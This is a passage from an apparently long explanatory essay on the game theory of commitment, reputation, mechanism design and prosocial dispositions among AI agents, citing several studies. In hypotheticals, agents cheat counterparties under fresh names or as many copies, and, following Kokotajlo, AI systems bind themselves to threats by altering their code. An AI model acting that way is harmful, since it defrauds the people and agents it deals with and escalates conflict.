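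Splitting the exchange therefore cuts the necessary deposit from just over 10 to just over 1, and the most A can lose from 10 to 1. With a hundred steps, a deposit of just over 0.1 would be enough. However, splitting requires more checking, because someone has to confirm every delivery.

Without a deposit, the small steps don't help. B would keep its unit at the tenth step, since there is no further trade to lose. A therefore won't hand over its own tenth unit, which makes the ninth step the last possible trade. B would cheat there too, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier trade back to the first, as in the centipede game.

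Deng and Conitzer found the same difficulty with gradual disarmament in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. They let each player repeatedly lower a cap on its own probability of defecting. The cap can also represent something like the share of an agent's resources that it can put to hostile use. The player due to make the last cut has no reason to make it, so nobody makes the cut before it either.

They solve this by making the end unpredictable. After each cut, a coin flip determines whether the players stop and play the game or continue disarming. In their example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4. The process works if the chance of stopping is at most two thirds and the cuts are small enough. With a fair coin, each player has to keep at least two thirds of its current cap at every cut. As the chance of stopping approaches zero, each player's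 expected payoff approaches 3.

Gradual disarmament of this kind can achieve much more than giving up whole strategies. Deng and Conitzer prove that the players can match or exceed any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone. The same method could work for the ten-unit swap only if the goods could be divided indefinitely, since ten whole units run out at a step both agents can foresee.

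Many tasks don't split well. An agent that converts a dataset can deliver and get paid in batches, provided each batch is useful without the rest. But a half-adapted water treatment unit may be worth no more to the aquarium than a plain one, so the supplier would still bear most of the cost before the buyer had anything to lose.

### Changing the timing

Automated agents compete to move first on stock exchanges. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share at £100, and then public news raises the share's value to £101. Other firms' algorithms rush to buy at the old price while the seller's algorithm rushes to cancel the offer. Most exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival, so one firm wins the race even if every firm saw the news at the same moment.

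Each firm can gain by being slightly faster, but much of the spending on speed is wasted because rivals match it. Firms that post offers also have to charge more to cover their losses when others are faster. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, describe this as a flaw in the market's design. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes all trades at a single price.

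In a batch auction the seller usually has time to withdraw the old offer. If it doesn't, the buyers bid against each other and push the price towards £101. With an auction every tenth of a second, a lead of ten microseconds matters only if the news arrives in the last ten microseconds, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval. Extra speed is therefore worth very little to the firms, though they are as selfish as before.

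Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured how much these races cost in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. They used nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, because ordinary market data show only the winners. They found 537 races a day for the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds.

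The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume in those shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. They put the total at stake in global stock markets at around $5 billion a year.

The evidence that the problem exists is stronger than the evidence for how much a redesign would help. Aquilina and colleagues observed the races directly, but they calculated the 17% by dividing race profits (0.53 hundredths of a percent of the trading outside races) by the average trading cost (just over 3 hundredths of a percent). They did not study an exchange before and after it changed its rules, and they extrapolated the global figure from one exchange.

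### Recommending moves

A designer may improve an outcome just by telling agents what to do, even if they are free to ignore the advice. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow crossing. If both slow down, each gets 6. If one speeds up while the other slows down, the one that speeds up gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both speed up, they crash and each gets 0.

Suppose a recommender picks one of three plans with equal probability: both robots slow down, only the first speeds up, or only the second speeds up. It tells each robot only its own part. A robot told to speed up can infer that the other will slow down, so it obeys and gets 7 instead of 6. A robot told to slow down can infer that the other is equally likely to slow down or speed up. It expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from speeding up, so it obeys too.

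Game theorists call this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium. It gives each robot 5 on average. If the robots instead randomised independently in equilibrium, each would average 4⅔ and they would sometimes crash.

*Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (Sun and Nayyar, 2026) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. A designer makes new recommendations at each step, and, as in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, following them must remain each agent's best choice from every point onward, even after someone has ignored earlier advice.

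The algorithm works by backward induction. At each step, it computes the probability of recommending each pair of actions in every possible state. It sets these probabilities to serve the designer as well as possible without letting either agent gain by disobeying. Finding them is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

Recommendations help when an agent's best move depends on what it expects another agent to do at the same time. They can't solve the hold-up problem or the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where advice to pay 11 or to cooperate would have no more effect than a promise to do so.

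### Handing moves to a mediator

A mediator has more power than a recommender because it can act for the agents that want it to. In the model by the game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, the mediator publishes a plan in advance, and each agent then decides whether to let the mediator move for it. The mediator can't force anyone to take part, but its plan can depend on who does.

Take the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. The mediator announces that if both players hand over their moves, it will cooperate for both. If only one does, it will defect on that player's behalf. Row's payoff comes first:

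| Row's choice | Column hands over | Column cooperates itself | Column defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate itself | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect itself | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Column does, Row does at least as well by handing over to the mediator as by acting for itself. If Column hands over, Row gets 3 by doing the same and at most 1 otherwise. Column is in the same position, so both have good reason to hand over. It is still an equilibrium for both to act for themselves and defect, but only because neither player would gain by handing over if the other did not.

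A mediator could also solve the hold-up game. It would announce that if both sides hand over their moves, it will have the unit adapted and sell it at 11, which gives the seller 3 and the buyer 11. If only the seller takes part, the mediator leaves the unit plain and accepts any positive price, so the buyer gets at most 10. If only the buyer takes part, the mediator offers 1 for either unit, so the seller gets at most 1. Both sides therefore do better by taking part.

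The buyer has to hand over its move before the seller spends anything. If it could wait, it would let the mediator adapt the unit for the seller and then name its own low price. The mediator also has to control the adaptation or be able to check it. That is plausible when the work is running code or releasing a file, but less so when it is cutting pipes in a workshop.

Another danger with more than two agents is that some will deviate together. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* cites work in which mediators that act for the players can produce equilibria that withstand such joint deviations. Researchers have since tested mediators and deposits with language models, and a related proposal would have a mediator choose how AI agents are designed instead of making their moves.

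### What the designer has to know

Redesigning the moves and the rules requires someone who knows the payoffs and can impose the rules. The deposit of just over 1 works because a unit costs 1 to deliver, and it would fail if the true cost were 3. Kleinberg and colleagues' designer has to know the rewards to decide which moves to delete, and Sun and Nayyar assume that the designer knows every agent's rewards and that everyone can see the current state. If agents' principals keep their budgets and goals private, an operator won't have this information.

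Designers reply that some rules require very little information about the agents. A batch auction works even if the exchange doesn't know what anyone thinks a share is worth. To set a deposit, a designer needs to know only an upper limit on what an agent could save by cheating, although a larger safety margin ties up more money.

Designers can also write rules that give agents a reason to reveal what they know. Mechanism design is the study of such rules, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) surveys it along with a parallel Russian tradition. A mechanism specifies what messages agents can send and what outcome follows from them. It is incentive compatible in the strongest sense if honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others report.

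The Vickrey auction is a well-known example. Suppose two agents want the same hour on a computer, which is worth 7 to one and 5 to the other. The higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. If both bid honestly, the first agent wins and pays 5. Bidding less wouldn't reduce what it pays and might make it lose the hour. The second agent could win only by bidding above 7, and would then pay more than the hour is worth to it. The operator can therefore give the hour to the agent that values it more without knowing either value in advance.

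Getting good results in every equilibrium is harder. In the hold-up game both sides know whether the seller adapted the unit, so an operator could ask them. Suppose the operator sets a price of 11 if both report "adapted" and 1 if both report "plain", and cancels the sale and fines each side 20 if they disagree. Once the seller has adapted the unit, honest reports form an equilibrium, because neither side wants to cause a disagreement. But two false reports of "plain" also form an equilibrium, and the buyer prefers it because the price is 10 lower.

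Novikov distinguishes partial implementation, where at least one equilibrium gives the outcome the designer wants, from full implementation, where all of them do. A related measure in the Russian tradition is based on how well a set of rules performs in its worst equilibrium. A designer who can't count on agents to choose the better equilibrium, or to break ties helpfully, should use the stricter standard. A very small bonus can often break a tie by making an agent prefer the intended move.

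Redesigning the rules has limits. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if there are at least three possible outcomes and agents may have any preferences over them, honesty is always best only under rules that let one agent dictate the result. Payments help auctions avoid this problem because the designer can assume that every agent prefers to pay less.

A designer who knows the right rules must also be able to enforce them. A platform can enforce rules on transactions that pass through it, but agents may be able to deal elsewhere. Aquilina and colleagues note that the same American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so one exchange can't set the rules for the whole market.

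The agents also have to trust the operator. An operator that holds a deposit of 10 could keep it after a successful exchange, which would recreate the hold-up problem, with the operator exploiting the agents. Splitting the exchange into ten steps also reduces this risk, because the operator then holds little more than 1.

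## The case that repetition, reputation or different agents are enough

Commitment devices and new rules usually need an enforcer the agents can trust, such as a court or a platform operator. Agents that expect to deal with each other again may not need one, because each can respond to a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later. Developers can also avoid the need for an enforcer by building agents that keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it.

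### When a promise is worth keeping

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. In each round, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both agents follow grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting in every later round.

Whether these plans form an equilibrium depends on the weight δ that each agent puts on the future. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away counts δ² times as much, and so on. Cooperating forever is therefore worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

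3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

The weight can stand for patience or for the chance of another round. If that chance is 0.5, the agents can expect one more round on average. This is just enough to deter defection, because an agent that defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round.

The threat is credible because defecting is the best response to an agent that will defect. The punishment doesn't have to last forever. If the agents go back to cooperating after three rounds of mutual defection, δ has to be about 0.54 instead of 0.5, and a single mistake no longer ends cooperation for good.

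Solving hold-up takes a longer relationship. Suppose the buyer promises to pay 11 for every adapted unit, the seller stops adapting units for good if the buyer ever pays less, and an indifferent seller accepts a price of 0. By paying nothing, the buyer saves 11 now but gets 10 instead of 11 from every later deal. It therefore keeps its promise only if it expects at least 11 more deals, so δ must be at least 11/12. At a price of 9, the buyer saves only 9 by cheating and loses 3 in each later deal, so three more expected deals are enough. The seller may benefit from accepting a lower price, because the buyer then has more to lose by cheating.

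### The folk theorem

The folk theorem extends this reasoning to repeated games in general. If the players put enough weight on the future, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives them any average payoffs they could produce with some pattern of moves. This holds as long as each player gets more than it could secure if the others tried to keep its payoff down. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

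Punishing can also hurt the punisher, so some of these equilibria depend on threats that aren't credible. Later versions of the theorem fix this with punishments that last a limited time and, in some cases, rewards for players who punish. The same range of payoffs is then possible in subgame-perfect equilibria, though with more than two players the theorem requires an extra condition on the payoffs.

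Repetition has a big advantage over contracts here. No court can verify whether the seller adapted the unit, but the buyer and seller both know. They can make their future dealings depend on it, without an option contract or a deposit.

The folk theorem's weakness is that it allows so many outcomes. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting in every round is an equilibrium however patient the agents are. Equilibria can also be lopsided. Suppose the agents plan for Column to defect while Row cooperates in 60% of rounds, and for both to cooperate in the rest. Row then averages 1.2 and Column 4.2. Row would still go along with this if it were patient enough and the alternative were mutual defection, which would give it 1 per round.

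Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks whether AI agents would reach an equilibrium without special training. Kang's agents use the history of play to update their beliefs about each other's strategies. Each agent then draws one of the strategies the others might be using at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each is, and picks the plan that does best against that strategy over the rest of the game. The random draw is meant to reflect how language models sample their outputs instead of always computing the best choice.

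Kang proves that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The proof assumes that each agent has a finite list of strategies its opponent might be using, including the actual one. It also assumes that the history of play eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response. The result does not cover some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, which has no equilibrium without randomising.

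This result establishes stability but not efficiency, since two agents that settle into permanent mutual defection satisfy the theorem as well as two that cooperate.

The same distinction matters in Kang's experiments, in which two copies of a small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, played each other in five repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every version of the agent always ended up in equilibrium, but mutual defection counts as an equilibrium. Kang then described a cooperative path in the prompt and told the agents to expect the other agent to follow it. Agents that planned ahead as in the theorem followed the path 99.5% of the time near the end of the guaranteed 200 rounds, while agents that chose a move directly or predicted only the opponent's next move never did.

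After those 200 rounds, the chance of another round was always 0.75. With Kang's payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when that chance is at least 0.4, so the simpler agents failed to cooperate even though the incentives favoured it. The planning agents showed they could carry out a cooperative plan that someone suggested to them, but this is weaker evidence that they would find one themselves.

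### End dates and reputation

If both agents know that round 100 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. That leaves no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and so on back to the first round, as in the ten-unit swap without a deposit. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, but some other games have more than one, and their players can sustain cooperation by using the better equilibrium in the final rounds as a reward.

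Many dealings between AI agents could have a known end. For example, an order may be for twelve batches of data, or a developer may have announced that it will retire the model one of the agents runs on. But the principal may carry on with a new agent, and then the relevant time horizon is the principal's.

Reputation can delay the breakdown. A reputation is what others believe about how an agent will act, based on its record. Suppose a buyer will deal with only two sellers, one after the other, and the second can see how the buyer treated the first. Both sellers think there is an 80% chance that the buyer is honest, meaning it always pays 11 for an adapted unit, and a 20% chance that it is selfish.

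A seller facing the last deal gains 3 if the buyer is honest and loses 8 if it isn't. The seller therefore adapts the unit if the chance that the buyer is honest is more than 8/11, or about 73%. If a selfish buyer cheats the first seller, it gets 22 from that deal. The second seller then won't adapt, so the buyer gets 10 from the second deal, for a total of 32. If the buyer instead pays the first seller 11 and cheats only the second, it gets 11 from the first deal and 22 from the second, for a total of 33. The selfish buyer therefore behaves honestly until the last deal.

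With more deals, a much smaller chance of honesty is enough. For n deals, the first seller will adapt if that chance is above (8/11)ⁿ, which is about 4% for ten deals. The buyer becomes less reliable as the end approaches. In 1982, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that the same effect can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end.

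Reputation also works between agents that meet only once, but later sellers have to hear how a buyer behaved. If only half of them hear that a buyer cheated, a buyer at a price of 11 has to expect 22 more deals instead of 11 for honesty to be worthwhile. The sellers also have to believe what they hear. A buyer that paid nothing for an adapted unit can claim that the unit was plain, and outsiders cannot check.

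A buyer's good record in small deals is also weak evidence that it won't cheat in a large one. If the stakes in one deal were ten times as high, the buyer could save 110 by cheating and would still lose only 1 in each later deal of ordinary size.

### Agents without a lasting name

All of this assumes that a bad record follows the agent. Because people can easily create and delete AI agents, it may not.

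A buyer that can return under a new name after every deal has no record to protect. If sellers trust newcomers, it gets 22 from each deal by cheating and 11 by being honest. To deter cheating, a new name would have to cost at least 11, whether through an entry fee, a deposit or a period of worse terms. Honest newcomers would bear that cost too. Someone would also have to collect the fee or hold the deposit, so reputation would depend on the kind of institution it was supposed to replace.

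A thousand copies of one agent could also each cheat a different seller on the same day, before news of the cheating spread. The principal would save 11,000 and lose only one reputation. An agent that its deployer will delete after the current task has no later deals to lose.

A record attached to the principal would avoid much of this, since a company can't discard its identity as easily as it can rename an agent. But the sellers then need a reliable way to identify an agent's principal. The case for relying on reputation is therefore strongest for established firms that trade with one another often, and weakest for anonymous agents on an open network.

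### Agents that stick to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute agents in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if it reaches a step where it would otherwise choose differently.

If the biased planner that Kleinberg and colleagues studied were resolute, it would decide at the start to wait instead of taking a reward of 1 immediately. It would then turn down 6.86 at the fourth step and collect 13.03 at the fifth, without a designer deleting any of its options.

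In the hold-up game, a resolute buyer pays the 11 it promised. Critics object that once the seller has adapted the unit, paying 11 gives away money the buyer could keep. A buyer may benefit from a reputation for resolve, but that doesn't give it a reason to pay in the last deal. A defender of resolute choice would reply that an agent should compare whole plans. Buyers that keep such promises get 11, and buyers that break them get about 10 because nobody adapts a unit for them. That comparison is correct only if the seller can tell the two kinds of buyer apart.

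David Gauthier dealt with this condition in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His constrained maximisers cooperate with agents they expect to cooperate, as long as this leaves them better off than if nobody cooperated, and defect against the rest. Straightforward maximisers always defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose a share r of all agents are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other with probability p, and a straightforward maximiser fools one of them with probability q. With the payoffs above, constrained maximisers average r(1 + 2p) + (1 − r)(1 − q), while straightforward maximisers average r(1 + 4q) + (1 − r). Constrained maximisers do better if

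p/q > (1 + 3r)/(2r).

If half of the agents are constrained maximisers, the disposition benefits them only if they are more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled. If only a tenth are, the ratio has to be above 6.5. The disposition therefore benefits agents most when it is already common, and the first developers to build such agents would have to make them very good at recognising each other.

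### Agents that expect others to predict them

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) goes further and assumes that every player can predict the others perfectly. It starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Some people take both boxes because the contents are already fixed. Others take only the closed box because they reason that the predictor would have foreseen any other choice.

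Standard game theory assumes that players reason like people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. When it is their turn, they treat the earlier moves as fixed. Fourny and colleagues study players who reason like people who take one box. These players assume that if they were going to choose differently, the earlier players would have predicted this and acted differently too.

In an assurance game between Peter and Mary, Peter can stop, which gives both players 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or exploit him, which gives her 2 and him −1. By backward induction, Mary would exploit him, so Peter stops. With perfect prediction, exploitation can't be the outcome, because Peter would have foreseen it and stopped. So if he trusts Mary, she will cooperate. Trusting her therefore gives him 1 instead of 0, so he trusts her and she cooperates.

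Fourny and colleagues prove that every finite game in which players see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes has exactly one such equilibrium, and that it is Pareto-efficient.

Some players can still lose from the change. Suppose stopping gives Peter 1 and Mary 4. If Peter trusts Mary instead, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 2, or exploit him, which gives him 0 and her 3. By backward induction, Peter stops. With perfect prediction, both players rule out exploitation as before, so Peter expects 2 from trusting Mary and trusts her. Mary then gets 2 instead of 4, and total surplus falls from 5 to 4. The outcome is still Pareto-efficient because Peter would get less in either of the other outcomes.

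The assumptions are also very strong, since every player must reason this way and know that all the others do. If Peter mistakenly trusts a Mary who doesn't reason this way, she gets 2 in the original game and he gets −1.

### Agents that care about the total

A more practical proposal is to give agents a stake in each other's payoffs. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that rules and contracts alone cannot always get selfish agents to the best outcome. A contract can depend only on what its enforcer can observe, so it has to treat two situations that look the same to the enforcer alike, even if the best actions in them differ.

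Suppose two firms' agents build software together. A contract can punish an agent that contributes nothing, but it may be unable to distinguish careful work from careless work. Each agent then does careless work to save effort. Huang and colleagues prove that if every contract leaves some chance of a situation where the best outcome is not an equilibrium, no contract can fully remove the expected loss in total payoff.

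This theorem adds less than it seems to, because its main assumption is close to its conclusion. If the best outcome is never an equilibrium in some situations, selfish agents can't reach it there by playing an equilibrium. The more useful results describe when the assumption holds. In a strict social dilemma, for example, it holds if cheating leaves exactly the same evidence as cooperating, or if the gain from cheating is greater than the largest penalty the enforcer can impose.

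Those conditions don't cover every case in which a court lacks information. The option contract at 11 solves the hold-up problem without any check on the adaptation, if the parties can't renegotiate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar argument by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, and note that others have disputed its assumption about renegotiation.

In Huang and colleagues' model, a prosocial agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of all agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 + 6λ by cooperating and 5 + 5λ by defecting, so it cooperates if λ is at least 2. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best outcome is an equilibrium whenever λ is high enough and the agents can tell which outcome is best. They also prove that any efficient equilibrium among selfish agents remains an equilibrium when the agents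 are prosocial.

However, caring about the total is different from being fair. In the hold-up game, the price only moves money between the two sides, so a prosocial buyer still offers as little as possible. If λ is above 2, a prosocial seller adapts the unit even though it expects to get nothing for it. The total rises to 14, but the seller loses 8 while the buyer gains 22. Huang and colleagues note that maximising the total can be unfair, and they designed their experiments so that the outcome with the highest total was also fair and best for each agent.

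They tested five language models on one-shot dilemmas with hidden effort. One group of agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, a second had instructions to maximise the group's, and a third had neither. The table lists how often agents reached the best total in the Prisoner's Dilemma, averaged over the five models:

| Agents' instructions | No contract | Contract enforced by code |
|---|---|---|
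| Maximise own payoff | 0% | 39% |
| Neither | 9% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 99.9% |

In a version without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. This fits the theory that contracts fail mainly when agents can take actions they don't cover, such as hidden effort.

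The experiment is weaker evidence that prosocial agents are necessary. An agent that is told to maximise the group's payoff and can see the payoffs only has to follow its instructions. Among agents given neither instruction, the contract produced most of the cooperation.

Huang and colleagues also ran a game in which five agents fish from a shared pond that can run out of fish. Averaged over all contract conditions, the pond lasted about four months longer with five prosocial agents than with five selfish ones. But they warn that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse.

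Most models don't seem to be prosocial by default. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how the five models played simple dilemmas without instructions. It was close to zero for four of them and clearly positive only for GPT-4o, the oldest.

### Training the disposition in

Developers could build in a disposition by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples or rewards. Huang and colleagues suggest this as a deeper alternative to their prompts but did not test it.

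The effect would depend on which preferences the developer chose. Training an agent to maximise its own payoff more consistently could correct greedy choice but would not solve hold-up.

Moral preferences other than caring about the total can change the outcome. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull have studied agents that put some weight κ on what they would get if everyone acted as they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, such an agent gets 3 by cooperating with a cooperator. Defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, because universal defection would give each agent 1. The agent therefore cooperates if κ is at least 0.5. The condition for δ in the repeated game is the same, but here the agents meet only once.

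Kang objects that competing developers are unlikely to all give their agents the same extra training. A developer may also prefer an agent that keeps more of the gains for the paying customers it represents in negotiations.

### Whether others have to see the disposition

Defenders of commitment devices can reply that a disposition helps only if others can see it, and that a visible disposition is itself a kind of commitment. This is largely right in the hold-up game, where a buyer willing to pay 11 still gets a plain unit if the seller thinks it is selfish. Gauthier's constrained maximisers also need to recognise one another, much as FairBots cooperate only after proving something about each other's code. Huang and colleagues themselves suggest that agents could inspect each other's source code for prosociality.

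The reply doesn't apply in the same way to agents that cooperate unconditionally. A seller with λ above 2 adapts the unit whether or not the buyer knows anything about its preferences. Two sufficiently prosocial agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without information about each other, but they need that information to keep selfish agents from exploiting them.

Counterparties also don't always have to inspect each agent. A seller facing a single deal will adapt the unit if it knows that more than 73% of buyers keep their word, even if it can't tell which ones. If a few widely used models were reliably honest, knowing that could be enough for sellers, and no buyer would have to bind itself.

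But an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions as well as its model. Huang and colleagues turned selfish agents into prosocial ones by changing their prompts, and a principal could do the reverse just as easily. A seller that relies on a model's good record would therefore also need some assurance about this buyer's instructions.

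## The case against giving agents more power to commit

A device that can hold an agent to a promise can usually hold it to a threat or an excessive demand as well. Agents may also bind themselves too early, or make promises that steer others towards a worse outcome. And when sellers bind themselves, their customers may pay more.

### Races to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. Row's payoff comes first:

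| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent wants to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. If neither can commit and nothing singles out one of them to give way, the natural equilibrium is for each to go straight half the time. Each then gets an average payoff of 2, and they crash in a quarter of games.

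Now suppose each agent can irrevocably bind itself to go straight. If only Row does so and Column sees it, Column swerves and Row gets 4. If each binds itself before seeing the other's commitment, both get 0.

Agents may take this risk even if they understand it perfectly. Suppose each binds itself with probability q, and if neither does, they play the ordinary game, which is worth 2 to each. Binding is worth 4(1 − q), because it brings 4 unless the other agent also binds itself. Waiting is worth q + 2(1 − q), because an agent that sees the other's commitment swerves and gets 1. The two are equal when q is 2/3, and in that equilibrium each agent averages 4/3 and they crash in 47% of games. Both would be better off without the device, unless they could agree on which of them would use it.

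In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that commitment races could be a general problem for advanced AI systems. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the victim to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it is worried about its reputation. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control the other. Which agent counts as first depends on what each knows about the other when it commits, rather than on clock time, so both have a reason to commit before they have learned or thought very much.

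Agents that only want to protect themselves can still end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that bind themselves to punish unfair demands but define fairness differently. Suppose they share ten hours on a computer, and A can use all ten but B can use at most five. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each five hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, so A gets 6⅔ hours and B gets 3⅓. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B on the Nash solution, their demands total 11⅔ hours, and each has bound itself to punish the other.

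One objection is that capable agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that they would weigh the danger against the advantage of committing early, and would still commit sooner than is good for them as a group. Committing also means giving up the freedom to respond to new information, which should make agents more hesitant. But better information doesn't always help in a race like this, because the agent that learns that the other has committed is the one that has to back down.

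Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system can make a commitment just by altering its code, that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are, and that people do behave this way when no authority can stop them. He isn't certain the problem is big. His argument is informal, and it applies less to agents that have a policy of refusing to reward threats, provided others know about the policy before they commit.

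A promise to go straight unless the other agent has bound itself to do the same may not work, according to a 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems. If Row makes this promise, Column does best to commit unconditionally to going straight and collect 4. Row can foresee this, so it may prefer an unconditional commitment too.

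Removing the delay is a more promising remedy. A registry could accept one commitment at a time and publish it immediately, so that each agent sees all earlier commitments before making its own. In Chicken, the second agent would then swerve, and the total payoff would be 5, compared with 4 when nobody can commit. But the first agent would get 4 of the 5, so agents would race to the registry, much as trading firms race to reach an exchange.

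### Promises that lead to a worse outcome

Promises to pay seem less dangerous than commitments to go straight in a game of chicken, but they can also cause problems. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, journal version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie study players who make binding offers of payment before a game. They find that the outcome isn't always efficient, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write.

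In their main example, two players each decide whether to contribute to something that both can use. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other player gets 4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without promises neither contributes and both get 0.

Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then at least as good as not contributing whatever the other does, so they can reach 2 each. But Row can do better with a different promise. If it offers Column 1.1 for every contribution, including Row's own, while Column's promise stays the same, the payoffs are:

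| | Column contributes | Column does not |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Row does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Row has made contributing expensive for itself, so Column knows Row won't contribute. Column's best response is to contribute alone for a payoff of 0.1. Row gets 2.9 instead of 2, but their total payoff falls from 4 to 3. Column has the same incentive to deviate, so the efficient pair of promises is not an equilibrium.

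Jackson and Wilkie trace this to what they call a player's solo payoff, the amount it could secure if it alone could make promises. With two players, neither will settle for less than its solo payoff, because it can cancel the other's promise by promising the same amount back and then add a promise of its own. In the example, each player's solo payoff is 3, but no outcome gives the two players more than 4 in total. Another of their games has an efficient equilibrium that gives each player 2. The players lose that equilibrium once they can make promises, because each has a solo payoff of 3.

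These results don't mean that promises are usually harmful. In the contribution game, even the lopsided outcome is better for both players than the 0 they get without promises. In a coordination game with one equilibrium worth 2 to each player and another worth 1 to each, promises leave only the better one.

The harmful promises also have in common that nobody has to agree to them. In the contracts that Christoffersen and colleagues studied, by contrast, one agent proposes and the others can refuse. Under the study's assumptions, every equilibrium is optimal. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that institutions such as limits on side contracts and binding adjudication should emerge where voluntary promises fail. The timing of offers may matter too. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that players who take turns making offers can support a certain type of efficiency more often than players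 who make offers simultaneously.

Simultaneous commitments can also be worse than none at all. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies games in which an informed sender advises a receiver, who then acts. One of the examples could describe a buyer choosing between a seller's part and a rival's part for a job. There are two equally likely kinds of job, L and R, and only the seller knows which kind this is. The seller's payoff comes first:

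| Job | Buyer chooses the seller's part | Buyer chooses the rival's part |
|---|---|---|
| L | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| R | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without commitments, the seller always recommends its own part, so the buyer learns nothing from the advice. The buyer still chooses that part, because it is worth 2 on average and the rival's part is worth 1. The seller gets 4, and the total is 6.

Now suppose both sides commit to pay a penalty to an outside party if the buyer chooses the seller's part for job R, 5 for the seller and 12 for the buyer. The seller gives honest advice, because selling the wrong part would leave it with −1. The buyer follows the advice and averages 3, but the seller averages only 2. The total falls to 5, even though neither side pays a penalty.

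The seller can't get back to 4 by dropping its own penalty, because its advice would become worthless again. The buyer's penalty would make the seller's part worth −4 on average if the buyer always chose it, so the buyer would choose the rival's part and leave the seller with 0. This equilibrium also depends on the buyer expecting that, if it changed its own commitment, the two would fall back on worthless advice. The example shows only that things could go wrong, because another equilibrium with simultaneous commitments still has a total of 6.

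A fixed order of commitments solves part of the problem. If the sender commits first, the total in every equilibrium is at least as high as the receiver could produce by taking the best single action every time. If the receiver commits first, an efficient equilibrium always exists, but there may also be very bad ones:

| Who commits | Lowest total in the parts example | Does an efficient equilibrium always exist in such games? |
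|---|---|---|
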